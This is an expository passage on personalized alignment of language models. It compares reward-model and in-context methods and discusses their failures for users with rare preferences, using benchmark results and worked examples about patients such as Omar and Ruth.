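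To predict choices better, a developer has to model how people's rankings differ. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested several methods that attempt this on two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred answer, for people with rare preferences and people with common ones:

| Method | Personal-LLM, rare | Personal-LLM, common | DSP, rare | DSP, common |
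|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry model | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| GPO, a personalized model | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| P-RLHF, a personalized model | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| Extra weight on rare preferences | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so some of these models did worse than guessing for people with rare preferences, probably because they predicted the majority's choice for people who wanted the opposite. GPO did this even though it had information about the individual user.

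PAFO trains a specialist model for each group and then trains a single model to reproduce the specialists' judgements, so the single model doesn't need to know which group a new user belongs to. It does only about two points better than giving rare preferences extra weight. Extra weight helped on these benchmarks but not with the film system's grey sheep. The minorities in these benchmarks share a preference that a model can learn from the group, but grey sheep may have no such group.

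Some evidence suggests that small groups need not get worse predictions than large ones. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts users into groups of very different sizes, and its accuracy was 65.2% with every group weighted equally and 65.3% with every test case weighted equally. But the method assigns everyone to one of its learned groups, even someone who fits none of them, and good average accuracy in that group could hide poor predictions for that person.

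A developer could also report how uncertain each estimate is, so that the assistant can ask for more information when an estimate is too uncertain. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a method that starts from a shared guess about how people trade off qualities such as rich style and clarity, then updates it with 10 or 25 comparisons from one person. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so about 89% of the time.

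That figure is an average over people, so it can mask the same problem that an average error does. In the worked example with four answers per person, the 90% range is the shrunk estimate plus or minus 1.16. It contains the stable position of 90% of people overall and 98% of people at the population mean, but only 25% of people three standard deviations from the mean. The range is equally wide for everyone, so an assistant that asked further questions only when the range was wide would not ask these people more than anyone else.

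## Learning a separate reward for each person

A model can learn from other people's comparisons to score a few qualities, such as length and warmth. An assistant that knows little about Ruth can still estimate how much weight she gives to each one. Many personalized reward models work this way.

### Features and weights

The reward for answer a to prompt x is

r(x, a) = λ · φ(x, a) = λ₁φ₁(x, a) + λ₂φ₂(x, a) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, a)

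Here φ(x, a) is a list of J features of the answer, which are the same for all users, and λ is one user's list of weights.

Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, each scored from 0 to 1. Ben cares mostly about brevity and Carla mostly about warmth:

| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Reward for Ben, λ = (3, 1) | Reward for Carla, λ = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and blunt | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
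| Longer and gentle | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

With the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that Ben will choose the blunt answer 77% of the time and that Carla will choose the gentle one equally often. Their combined choices would split evenly, so a pooled model trained on both would learn no preference.

In practice, algorithms learn the features instead of people naming them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, PReF, which uses comparisons labelled with the identity of the person who made them. A neural network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs J numbers, which are the features. Training adjusts the network and every user's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

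This is less stable than fitting a pooled model, because the features and weights multiply each other and the algorithm can settle on a poor combination. PReF therefore starts from a rough solution. It puts the choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, and finds the J patterns that best reproduce the table. The solution is also not unique. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the rewards unchanged, and so does mixing the features together and adjusting the weights to match. A penalty on large weights keeps the numbers from drifting, but a learned feature may not correspond to a quality people would recognize, such as brevity or warmth.

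With the network fixed, a new user's weights can be estimated by logistic regression. The penalty pulls the weights toward zero when the user has made few comparisons. PReF chooses each new comparison by finding the pair of answers for which its current estimate is most uncertain. If Ben has already made his view of brevity clear, the next pair might be equally brief but differ in warmth. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 of these comparisons are enough to estimate the weights.

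The developer can then have a language model write several drafts and pick the one with the highest reward for Ben, or use the reward to steer the model as it writes. Neither method requires a separate language model for each user. In a test, real people preferred PReF's answers to the default answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 67% of the time. This figure alone does not show how much the personal weights contributed, because answers chosen to suit the average participant might also have beaten the default.

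### A taste that no feature captures

Omar has cancer. He likes warm answers, but he objects to metaphors that turn his illness into an enemy or a journey, and nobody else in the training data minds them. Suppose the assistant writes two answers with the same brevity, 0.5, and the same warmth, 0.8, and only one of them contains a metaphor. The gap between their rewards is

λ₁(0.5 − 0.5) + λ₂(0.8 − 0.8) = 0

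The gap is zero whatever λ₁ and λ₂ are. The model gives each answer a 50% chance, although Omar would choose the plain one every time.

The model can also mistake his objection for a different one. Suppose Omar compares 20 pairs of equally brief answers, each with one warm answer (0.8) and one cool answer (0.3). In 16 pairs the warm answer contains the metaphor, and in four the cool one does. He avoids the metaphor every time, so he picks the cool answer in 16 pairs. Without a penalty, the best-fitting weight on warmth solves

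1 / (1 + exp(−0.5λ₂)) = 4/20

which gives λ₂ ≈ −2.8. The model now predicts that Omar will choose a cool answer over a warm one 80% of the time, even when neither contains a metaphor, and the assistant starts writing to him coldly. If he made 200 comparisons with the same mix of answers, the estimate would be the same and the model would be more certain of it.

Training is unlikely to produce a metaphor feature. If 10,000 users each make 20 comparisons, the feature would improve predictions for only Omar's 20 comparisons out of 200,000. A feature that slightly improves predictions for thousands of users will fit the data better. The developer could allow more features, but would then have to estimate more weights for each user from the same few comparisons. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem either, because getting all 20 of Omar's choices wrong lowers overall accuracy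 by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Other ways to represent a user

Several other methods also combine a shared model with a short description of each person. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, each user has an ideal point u, and answers closer to it score higher. If f(a) is the position of answer a, the score is

−‖f(a) − u‖² = 2f(a) · u − ‖f(a)‖² − ‖u‖²

The last term is the same for every answer and the term before it is the same for every user, so the personal part is again features multiplied by weights. In PAL, each ideal point must be a mixture of a few prototype points learned from the population. If the prototypes represented people who like 50-word and 300-word answers, a mixture could represent somebody who likes 200 words but not somebody who likes 1,000. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not work for new users who fall outside the range of its prototypes.

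*LoRe* (2025) models each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions, with weights that cannot be negative and must sum to one. With only one reward function, its weight is always one, so every user would get the same ranking. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on simulated users with opposing tastes. With one reward function, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. A method can therefore fail to represent someone even when it includes the right feature, if it doesn't allow the weight that person gives it.

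Variational preference learning (VPL) trains a second network to summarize a user's comparisons in a short vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. The network produces a new user's vector without further fitting. *PerSPL* (2026) therefore groups VPL with GPO, which also takes a user's earlier choices as input, and separates both from PAL and LoRe, which fit parameters for each person. A reward model that takes the person as an input can represent tastes that depend on context, such as wanting warmth only with bad news. It would still have trouble predicting Omar's preferences, because the network has never learned to recognize an objection to metaphors.

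*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents P-RLHF, a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method gives the model a vector for each user, made of a shared part and a personal offset. A user who has made no comparisons gets only the shared part.

| Method | Personal part | What happens with a new user |
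|---|---|---|
| PReF | Weights, positive or negative | The developer fits them to 10–20 chosen comparisons |
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that sum to one | The developer fits them to a few comparisons |
| PAL | A mixture of prototypes | The developer fits the mixture to 10–20 comparisons |
| VPL | A vector summarizing the user's choices | A network computes it from the choices |
| P-RLHF | An offset from a shared vector | The model uses the shared vector |
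| Individual reward model | The whole model | The developer trains a new model |

An individual reward model could in principle learn Omar's objection, but only with enough comparisons from him.

### Learning when users are too alike

Even if the model has enough features for everybody, the features may be hard to learn when users are too alike. For example, if every user gives brevity exactly twice the weight of warmth, the model can learn the combination 2 × brevity + warmth from their choices, but not the two features separately.

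*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a theorem about this kind of learning. In each round, a user asks a question and chooses among sampled answers, and the learner updates its model. Regret is the value to the user of the best answer minus the value of the answer the model ranks first, summed over T rounds. The theorem depends on a condition called user diversity, which requires users' vectors λ to span every direction in which an error about the features could change somebody's best answer. The condition holds if the average of λλᵀ over users has full rank, meaning that no direction has zero weight for everyone.

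If the condition holds, the total expected regret of a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate never exceeds a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. Kang shows that if the condition fails, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The set of users is finite, and users and questions arrive at random.
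- Each user's reward is exactly λ · φ, for features within the family that the learner searches.
- Users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to more than two answers.
- The possible features and weights form a closed and bounded set, and rewards vary continuously with them.
- Each user's best answer to a question beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin.

The last two assumptions may already guarantee user diversity. Suppose two candidate models have almost the same user weights and differ only in features that users ignore. They then give almost the same rewards. Since the best answer wins by a fixed margin, a small enough difference in rewards cannot change which answer is best, so confusing the two models causes no regret. If this argument is right, the case with logarithmic regret cannot occur under Kang's assumptions. Kang's separate theorem about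 data collected in advance is stated without the diversity condition, which is consistent with this argument.

Even if the lower bound applies, it only describes slow learning. Omar has a different problem, because the model can never learn what he wants. Logarithmic regret only doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. If the model keeps ignoring metaphors, Omar loses about as much in the millionth round as in the first, and his total loss grows about a thousandfold over the same period. The theorem doesn't cover his case because it assumes that the features fully describe every user's reward.

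### A comparison of eight methods

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. Besides a pooled reward model and individual reward models, they included VPL, GPO, a reward-model version of P-RLHF, and a language model that saw the user's three most relevant earlier comparisons. The datasets differed greatly in how much users disagreed:

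| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which anyone disagreed | How often each user agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 paid annotators | 49% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% |

The reward-model version of P-RLHF was the most accurate on all three datasets, beating individual reward models, which came second, by up to 6%. When users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36%. On the summaries of Reddit posts in TL;DR, where the real annotators mostly agreed, all the methods did about equally well except the language model that read earlier comparisons, whose accuracy was close to chance on every dataset.

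One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The individual model captured this user's preferences, the version of P-RLHF captured them only partly, and the pooled model failed to capture them. As with shrinkage, the method that was most accurate on average was not the best for the most unusual user.

An individual model needs far more data than a real person could supply. The individual models trained on the full Personal-LLM data used about 100,000 comparisons, which would take a person 55 years at five a day. For new users with only 30 to 300 comparisons, GPO came close to the accuracy of the fully trained individual models. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user did little better than pooling.

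Training a reward model on one person's preferences can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model that had already learned to favour safe answers and sound reasoning, then trained it further on a single user's choices. Its scores on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by up to 20% with the two simulated datasets but stayed roughly stable with TL;DR. The whole reward model was personal in this experiment, so the loss could be smaller when only a few weights are personal. The test measured how the reward model ranked answers, so it doesn't show whether an assistant trained with that model would write worse ones.

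### Users made from a few traits

Much of the evidence for personalized reward models comes from simulated users, whose tastes researchers construct from a short list of traits:

| Dataset | What determines a simulated user's choices |
|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4 follows one of six instructions about expertise, informativeness or style |
| TL;DR, relabelled by length | The user always prefers the longer summary, or always the shorter |
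| UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | The user cares about particular dimensions of quality |
| Personal-LLM | An existing reward model, or a mixture of several, picks the answer |

A mixture of existing reward models is a weighted sum of shared features, which is the formula that PReF and LoRe fit. A method with enough features could represent every Personal-LLM user built from such a mixture, and nobody like Omar can appear in the data. These users also never change their minds, though real people often do.

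Tests on "unseen" simulated users have the same weakness, because each new user is another combination of the same traits. Chen and colleagues used the version of TL;DR in which people differ only in the length they prefer. After ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of their other choices, compared with about 55% for a version of P-RLHF that could not learn from those comparisons. But both preferences, for long or short summaries, were already in the training data, so PAL only had to identify which one each person had. Two or three comparisons would usually be enough for that.

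Simulated annotators can also have preferences that no real person has. Li and colleagues relabelled TL;DR so that three of ten annotators always preferred the shorter summary. P-RLHF learned to give those three annotators empty answers. Li and colleagues count this as a success because an empty answer is the best one for someone who always prefers less text, but a real reader who asks for shorter summaries still wants a summary.

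Some recent methods do poorly even on simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested small reward models on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and Personal-LLM. The PLUS method, which summarizes a user's preferences in words, scored 52%, 59% and 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Researchers can use simulated users to test whether a method finds a preference known to exist. A method that fails this test will probably fail with real people too, but passing it does not show that real people's tastes have the same simple structure as those of simulated users.

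### Constructed answers for real users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Reward models then had to pick the answer that followed the list, without seeing the list. The best one tested, also Gemini 3 Flash, was right no more than 75.9% of the time in any of the three subject areas. When it received the list, it was right 98% to 99% of the time.

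The models received no personal information in the main test, so the gap does not directly measure how badly they use it. Ma and colleagues left out the user's history because general reward models have not learned to use it, and they found that adding the raw history made the models' predictions worse. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of the user's likely wishes, the predictions recovered and were often better than those made without the history.

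Without any information about the user, the models could do better than 50% only by recognizing which answer was better in general or by picking up on its style. Both were possible to some extent, since human raters gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4, and a simple classifier using only common words such as "the" and "of" identified the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. The users never chose between the answers, so the benchmark measures whether a model can work out a written list of wishes. A user might still have liked the other answer better.

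### Choices by real people

*P-GenRM* reports results on choices that people made in their own conversations with chatbots. The data come from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, a collection of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries, filtered for questions on which tastes might differ. The method reads some of a user's earlier choices, writes a description of the user and a list of weighted criteria for the current question, and scores the answers against them. It can repeat this several times and average the scores, and it can add scores based on the histories of similar users. With a language model of 8 billion parameters, the methods predicted this share of choices:

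| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| P-GenRM, one set of criteria | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 sets for the user and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

PAL, VPL and GPO all did worse than a model that ignored who was choosing. PAL was also more than 30 points less accurate than it was on simulated users who differed only in preferred response length. Similar users' histories helped only as a supplement to the user's own. Eight sets of criteria from similar users, with none from the user's own history, correctly predicted 57.7% of PRISM choices. Raising the number of similar users from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 64.6%.

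Because P-GenRM writes its criteria in words, it is not limited to a fixed set of features. It could write "avoids metaphors" for Omar if it inferred from his earlier choices that he objects to them. With a single set of criteria, it beats the pooled model on PRISM by only 2 points. Some of the further gain from averaging may come from reducing the model's inconsistency, which would help even if its criteria were not personal.

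Li and colleagues also tested P-RLHF on PRISM. It won or tied 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons with ordinary training. GPT-4o judged the answers in the role of each user, so no real user confirmed the result. Half of the 20 users were new to the model, so it had no personal offset for them.

Comparisons between methods mix the effect of personalization with other design differences. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by switching off the personal part of a single model. They write each user's weights as w + δ, where everyone shares w and δ is the user's own deviation, and then set every δ to zero. On Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, they used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. Including them gave no gain even among people with at least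 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted that person's choices no better than another user's weights did.

They also tried fitting deviations for 60 new users. With five comparisons per user, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared weights. With more comparisons, it rose to about the same level but never above it. The shared weights improved on the original reward model by about 3 points. A developer who compared the full model only with the original could easily credit that improvement to personalization.

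These results contradict the stronger claims for low-rank methods. *LoRe* reported more accurate predictions for new users than earlier methods. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce its accuracies, and its developers told them that a data-processing bug had affected the reported figures. On corrected data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones, fewer than the original reward model predicted.

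Eldagla and colleagues' own method could recover personal tastes that they had built into the data. On simulated users with known tastes, a person's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method would probably have detected a strong personal preference of the kind it can represent.

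The shared weights predicted about 67% of choices in Community Alignment. If those people were as inconsistent as the ten who repeated their comparisons after three days, even a perfect model of each person would predict only about 80%. The 13-point gap could include personal tastes as well as shared ones that the model missed. Eldagla and colleagues looked only for tastes that a weighted sum of at most 20 shared features can express, and they do not rule out weaker preferences or ones with a different form. An average over 200 people also does not show that somebody like Omar has no stable preference to learn.

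## Using what a person has said

Omar, who objects to metaphors that turn his cancer into an enemy, could simply tell the assistant so. The developer could store his sentence and add it to the model's input whenever he writes. Language models can follow written instructions, so this takes no metaphor feature, no comparisons and no change to the model's weights. Developers can use other records of what a person has said or chosen in the same way:

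| What goes into the input | What the model does with it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A stated instruction | Follows it | The model applies it where it doesn't belong |
| Memories from earlier conversations | Works personal facts into the answer | The personal facts make the answer worse |
| Past choices or writing | Continues the pattern | The examples are too few, or the model is too small to use them |
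| A written value profile | Favours what fits the described values | The description is wrong or too general |
| The answer to a clarifying question | Fills in what the request left out | The model never asks, or the person has no answer |

### Preferences in the wrong place

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested whether models ignore a stored preference when it doesn't suit the task. They wrote memories for ten invented users, each with about 150 entries. Five were preferences, such as using emojis or being called "Rambo". Models wrote 39 kinds of formal message on each user's behalf, such as a letter to a tax agent about a discrepancy. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message, and the researchers left out debatable cases.

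| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable ones applied when told to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

One loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All the models could list every preference when asked, so they had not forgotten any. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in two other models made them apply more of both the suitable and the unsuitable preferences. An explicit instruction to be selective worked much better and reduced the use of suitable preferences by at most four points. Much of the problem therefore lies in how developers word the input. Yoon and colleagues copied the format of OpenAI's memory feature but ran the models outside any product, and a deployed assistant may filter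 memories differently.

Omar's instruction could cause the same problem. The assistant should follow it when writing to him about his illness, but would be wrong to remove the metaphors from an article he wanted translated.

Deciding when a remembered fact belongs in an answer is harder. In the experiment where people judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries, ordinary use of memory brought no benefit and heavy use made answers less popular. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also tested a stricter instruction, to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. Participants preferred the answer with memories 43% of the time and the one without 41%, so the stricter instruction avoided the harm but added little. Supplying more history does not solve the problem, because long histories bring irrelevant material into the input, as *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*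 (2026) points out.

Developers who rely on AI judges may overestimate how often people prefer personalised answers. Given the same memories, AI judges and standard reward models picked the personalised answer far more often than the participants did. An AI judge predicted 60% of the participants' clear preferences, while a simple model trained on other participants' choices predicted 73%. The simple model used twelve features, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the person.

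### Examples instead of a reward model

A developer can also put a user's past choices into the input as examples. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, compared this with personalized reward models, including PReF, LoRe and VPL. They used each reward model to steer a language model as it wrote. At every step the language model proposes several likely next words (strictly, pieces of words), and each one gets a score:

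score = log(probability from the language model) + λ × (reward for this user)

The system writes the word with the highest score and repeats the process. The number λ sets how much the user's reward counts.

Rezk and colleagues used three main measures:

- Reward-model accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the user's preferred answer above the rejected one.
- Policy accuracy is the same share, calculated with the combined score that steers the writing.
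- ROUGE-1 is the overlap between the words the system writes and the words the user wrote for the same task.

If the first measure were a good guide to the second, ranking the methods by either would give much the same order. Kendall's tau measures how similar the two rankings are. It is the share of pairs of methods that they put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, tau was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model, so the two rankings agreed on 54% to 66% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On the PRISM conversations, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29.

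The TL;DR figures are imprecise because they come from only about eight methods. One method, which trains a small network for each user, ranked 77% of TL;DR pairs correctly by itself but only 50% to 55% when used for steering. LoRe was an exception, at 83% and 81%. The gap may be partly because reward models usually learn from complete answers, while steering requires them to score unfinished ones. But a method designed for unfinished text did not close the gap.

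Policy accuracy still only tests how a system ranks answers that already exist. To test writing, Rezk and colleagues used researchers' abstracts and the titles the researchers had given them. Each system read an abstract and wrote a title, which ROUGE-1 compared with the real one. The table gives the scores, out of 100, by the number of parameters in the language model:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
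|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Best reward-guided method | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| Random examples from the user | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| The user's most relevant examples | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, using the most relevant examples beat the best reward-guided method by about three points. The smallest model did worse with examples than without them.

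Ranking accuracy barely predicted the quality of the writing. A pooled reward model ranked 85% of title pairs correctly and LoRe 66%, yet with the largest language model both led to titles that scored 46.0. Another pooled model had the highest policy accuracy, 78%, but its titles scored only 38.9. Some earlier studies had missed this because they used a reward model to score the text it had steered. When Rezk and colleagues did the same, one pooled model rated its own output above unsteered text 99.9% of the time, although the titles were hardly any closer to the real ones.

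ROUGE-1 is a crude measure because it counts matching words and ignores their order and meaning. If a researcher's title is "Pooling preferences hides minority tastes", then "Minority tastes hides pooling preferences" would score 100, while "Averaging comparisons erases unusual people", which means nearly the same as the original, would score 0. With ten-word titles, a gain of three points is roughly one more matching word in every three titles. A researcher may also prefer a different title to the one they wrote. Rezk and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares meanings. At 7 billion parameters, the four rows of the table ranked in nearly the same order on BERTScore, with the most relevant examples again first.

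In this task, the most relevant examples may supply the vocabulary of the user's field as well as the user's style. A better measure of overlap wouldn't separate the two, but giving the model titles by someone else in the same field would. The ranking test has a similar flaw. The rejected title came from a different abstract, so a model could often pick the right title by its topic, without any information about the author. This may be why pooled models did so well.

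Rezk and colleagues recommend using examples rather than reward models with language models of 3 billion parameters or more. Their evidence supports this when the reward model steers the output word by word. They did not test having a reward model choose among finished drafts, which they considered too slow for the purpose.

### Training a model to use examples

A model that sees a user's past choices has to work out what those choices have in common, and ordinary training does little to teach this. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically to do it. Each training case contains a few choices by one user, typically four or eight, followed by a new question and two answers. Training raises the probability of the answer this user prefers. After training on many users, the model can adapt to a new one from the choices in its input, with no further training. In an extended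 version, the model first writes a description of the user and then an answer based on that description.

This takes far more data than Singh and colleagues could collect from people, so they generated over a million choices by invented users. For general questions, they had a language model write 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. A persona often didn't settle which of two answers the user would prefer. In those cases GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the persona that would explain the pick. This lowered the average uncertainty about a persona's choice from that of a 66–34 split to about that of a 97–3 split. Real people are much less consistent. They repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. A model trained on the invented users may learn to treat every choice as a sign of a lasting trait.

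In tests on invented users, an AI judge preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 83% of the time, or 90% when the FSPO model first wrote a description of the user. Simply showing the original model the same kind of examples gave a win rate of 63%.

Singh and colleagues then tested FSPO with 50 real people and 11 questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained on the same data without personal choices 72% of the time. This is better evidence than most methods have. It would be stronger if some participants had received answers based on a stranger's choices, because FSPO's training may also have improved its answers in ways that please everyone. The researchers deliberately avoided questions about values and kept to topics such as travel and hobbies, so the test provides little evidence about how to tell someone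 a prognosis.

A handful of choices can carry only so much information. As Singh and colleagues note, N choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, which is 256 for eight choices. Inconsistency lowers the limit considerably. If people pick the answer they really prefer 80% of the time, which would produce the 68% repeat rate, one choice carries at most

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

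Eight choices then carry at most 2.2 bits, enough to distinguish about five kinds of user. A sentence from Omar about metaphors could give the model more information than all eight choices.

### Value profiles

If a person hasn't written such a sentence, a language model can try to write it for them. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one model read a person's past ratings and describe the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model, trained on data from many people, used the description to predict the person's other ratings.

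They measured how much useful information survived the summary. A model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the rating the person actually gave. If L is the average loss, then

share of information kept = (L without personal data − L with profile) / (L without personal data − L with past ratings)

For example, if the three losses were 0.70, 0.63 and 0.60, the profile would keep 0.07/0.10, or 70%. The best profiles kept more than 70% on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. In the moral judgements dataset, the "raters" were abstract values and duties instead of people. Five datasets recorded demographics, and profiles were more informative than demographics on four of them. The exception was the survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor.

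A profile does not always have to be very individual to work. Sorensen and colleagues sorted everyone into eight groups and gave each group one shared profile. For political opinions and toxic language, predictions were about as good as with a separate profile for each person. On those topics, the individual profiles had mostly captured what type of person someone was. On the other two datasets, using eight shared profiles lost much more of the information.

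Sorensen and colleagues stress that a profile is a guess, because different values can explain the same ratings. A model might look at Omar's choices and write "prefers a detached tone", the same mistake a reward model would make. But Omar can read that sentence and correct it, which he could not do with a numerical weight.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, took profiles from a 57-item survey, which measures how much a person cares about each of 19 values, such as achievement or tolerance. For each request, a language model rated how relevant every value was. The system multiplied relevance by the person's score, told the answering model to favour the top two values, and named up to two relevant ones that the person cared little about. An AI rater then judged which values the answer expressed, and the researchers correlated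 that ranking with the person's own:

| Input | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Demographics | 0.13 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 |
| The values selected for the request | 0.37 |

Selecting a few relevant values worked better than supplying all of them, which fits the results on memory. Human readers saw a much smaller effect. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the selected values at 4.62 in the personalised answers and 4.44 in the ordinary ones. The researchers did not ask whether people liked the answers, because liking depends on more than values.

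The method worked least well for people who care most about power, status and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect the model's default training, which favours caring and cautious answers, works against these values. If so, the preferences of the many people the model learned from still shape its answers even when it is given one person's values.

### Do assistants ask when they should?

An assistant that infers a preference from old choices, memories or survey answers may be wrong about what the person wants now, and could often ask instead. An open question also lets people mention something the developer never thought of, as Omar would. In a shopping simulation in *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), two models found the right item less often when they were given the shopper's past purchases or ratings than when they were not. This was true for clothes, films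 and books.

Models seldom ask for missing information by default. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed either the stated goal alone or the goal and many of the details. A simulated user knew the full request and revealed a missing piece only when the model asked about it. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in at most 11% of cases.

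Some of this restraint is sensible. One of the altered requests reads "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications", and most people would understand that it calls for a summary. "Help me work on this article" is a better test. The table shows how often one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, asked a question:

| Version of the model | Goal removed | Goal and details removed | Complete request |
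|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Told to ask when unsure | 38% | 47% | 43% |
| Trained to ask | 88% | 91% | 5% |

When told to ask questions, the model questioned people who had already given it all the information it needed. *AcCoRD* (2026) similarly reports that weaker models, when told to reason about their uncertainty, asked so many questions that they ran out of turns before finishing the task. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their model by rewarding each question for the missing information it recovered and for how much it was likely to improve the final answer, and the model learned both when to ask and what to ask.

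Even so, it recovered at most 0.87 missing details per question, so finding four would take four or five questions. Real people may need more questions, because the simulated user always cooperated. Still, *Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites earlier research in which a single well-chosen question improved search results.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose that, among people like Ruth, half want a full prognosis. If the assistant doesn't ask, it will be wrong about half of them. If their answers reflect their settled view 80% of the time, an assistant that asks and follows the answer will be wrong about only 20%. Asking therefore prevents 30 mistakes per 100 people, and is worthwhile unless the annoyance of being asked is at least 30% as bad as a mistake.

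Now suppose 90% of people want the same thing. Out of 100 people, 18 will give the minority answer by mistake and only 8 will mean it, so someone who gives that answer still has a 69% chance of holding the majority view. One such answer shouldn't change what the assistant does, which makes asking for it pointless. But the 80% comes from choices between AI answers, and a plain request such as "please give me the numbers" is probably more reliable. An assistant that overrode such a request because most people want something else would make the error that personalization is supposed to prevent.

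People can also misreport what they want without noticing, as they did when an experiment swapped their chosen and rejected answers.

### Preferences that people have not formed yet

People have no settled view to report on many matters. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people what they wanted in a sweater, one feature at a time. Participants could answer directly, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one of the ten features. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so some of these could be answers that participants made up on the spot and would no longer give the next day.

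In the shopping simulation, the user could answer some questions immediately but had to see products or read explanations before forming other preferences. A typical conversation contained 6 to 10 questions, depending on the model, but no model uncovered more than 54% of the preferences that mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when given the full list of preferences at the start, but when it had to learn them through conversation, the user ended up with the right item only 28% of the time. The models showed examples but typically offered no explanations. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something the user had already said.

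Ruth's case is similar. She may not know whether she wants survival odds until she understands that a median survival of eight months means half of patients live longer. If an assistant explains this before asking her, her answer will be better informed, but she might decide differently if the assistant began with the half who die sooner.

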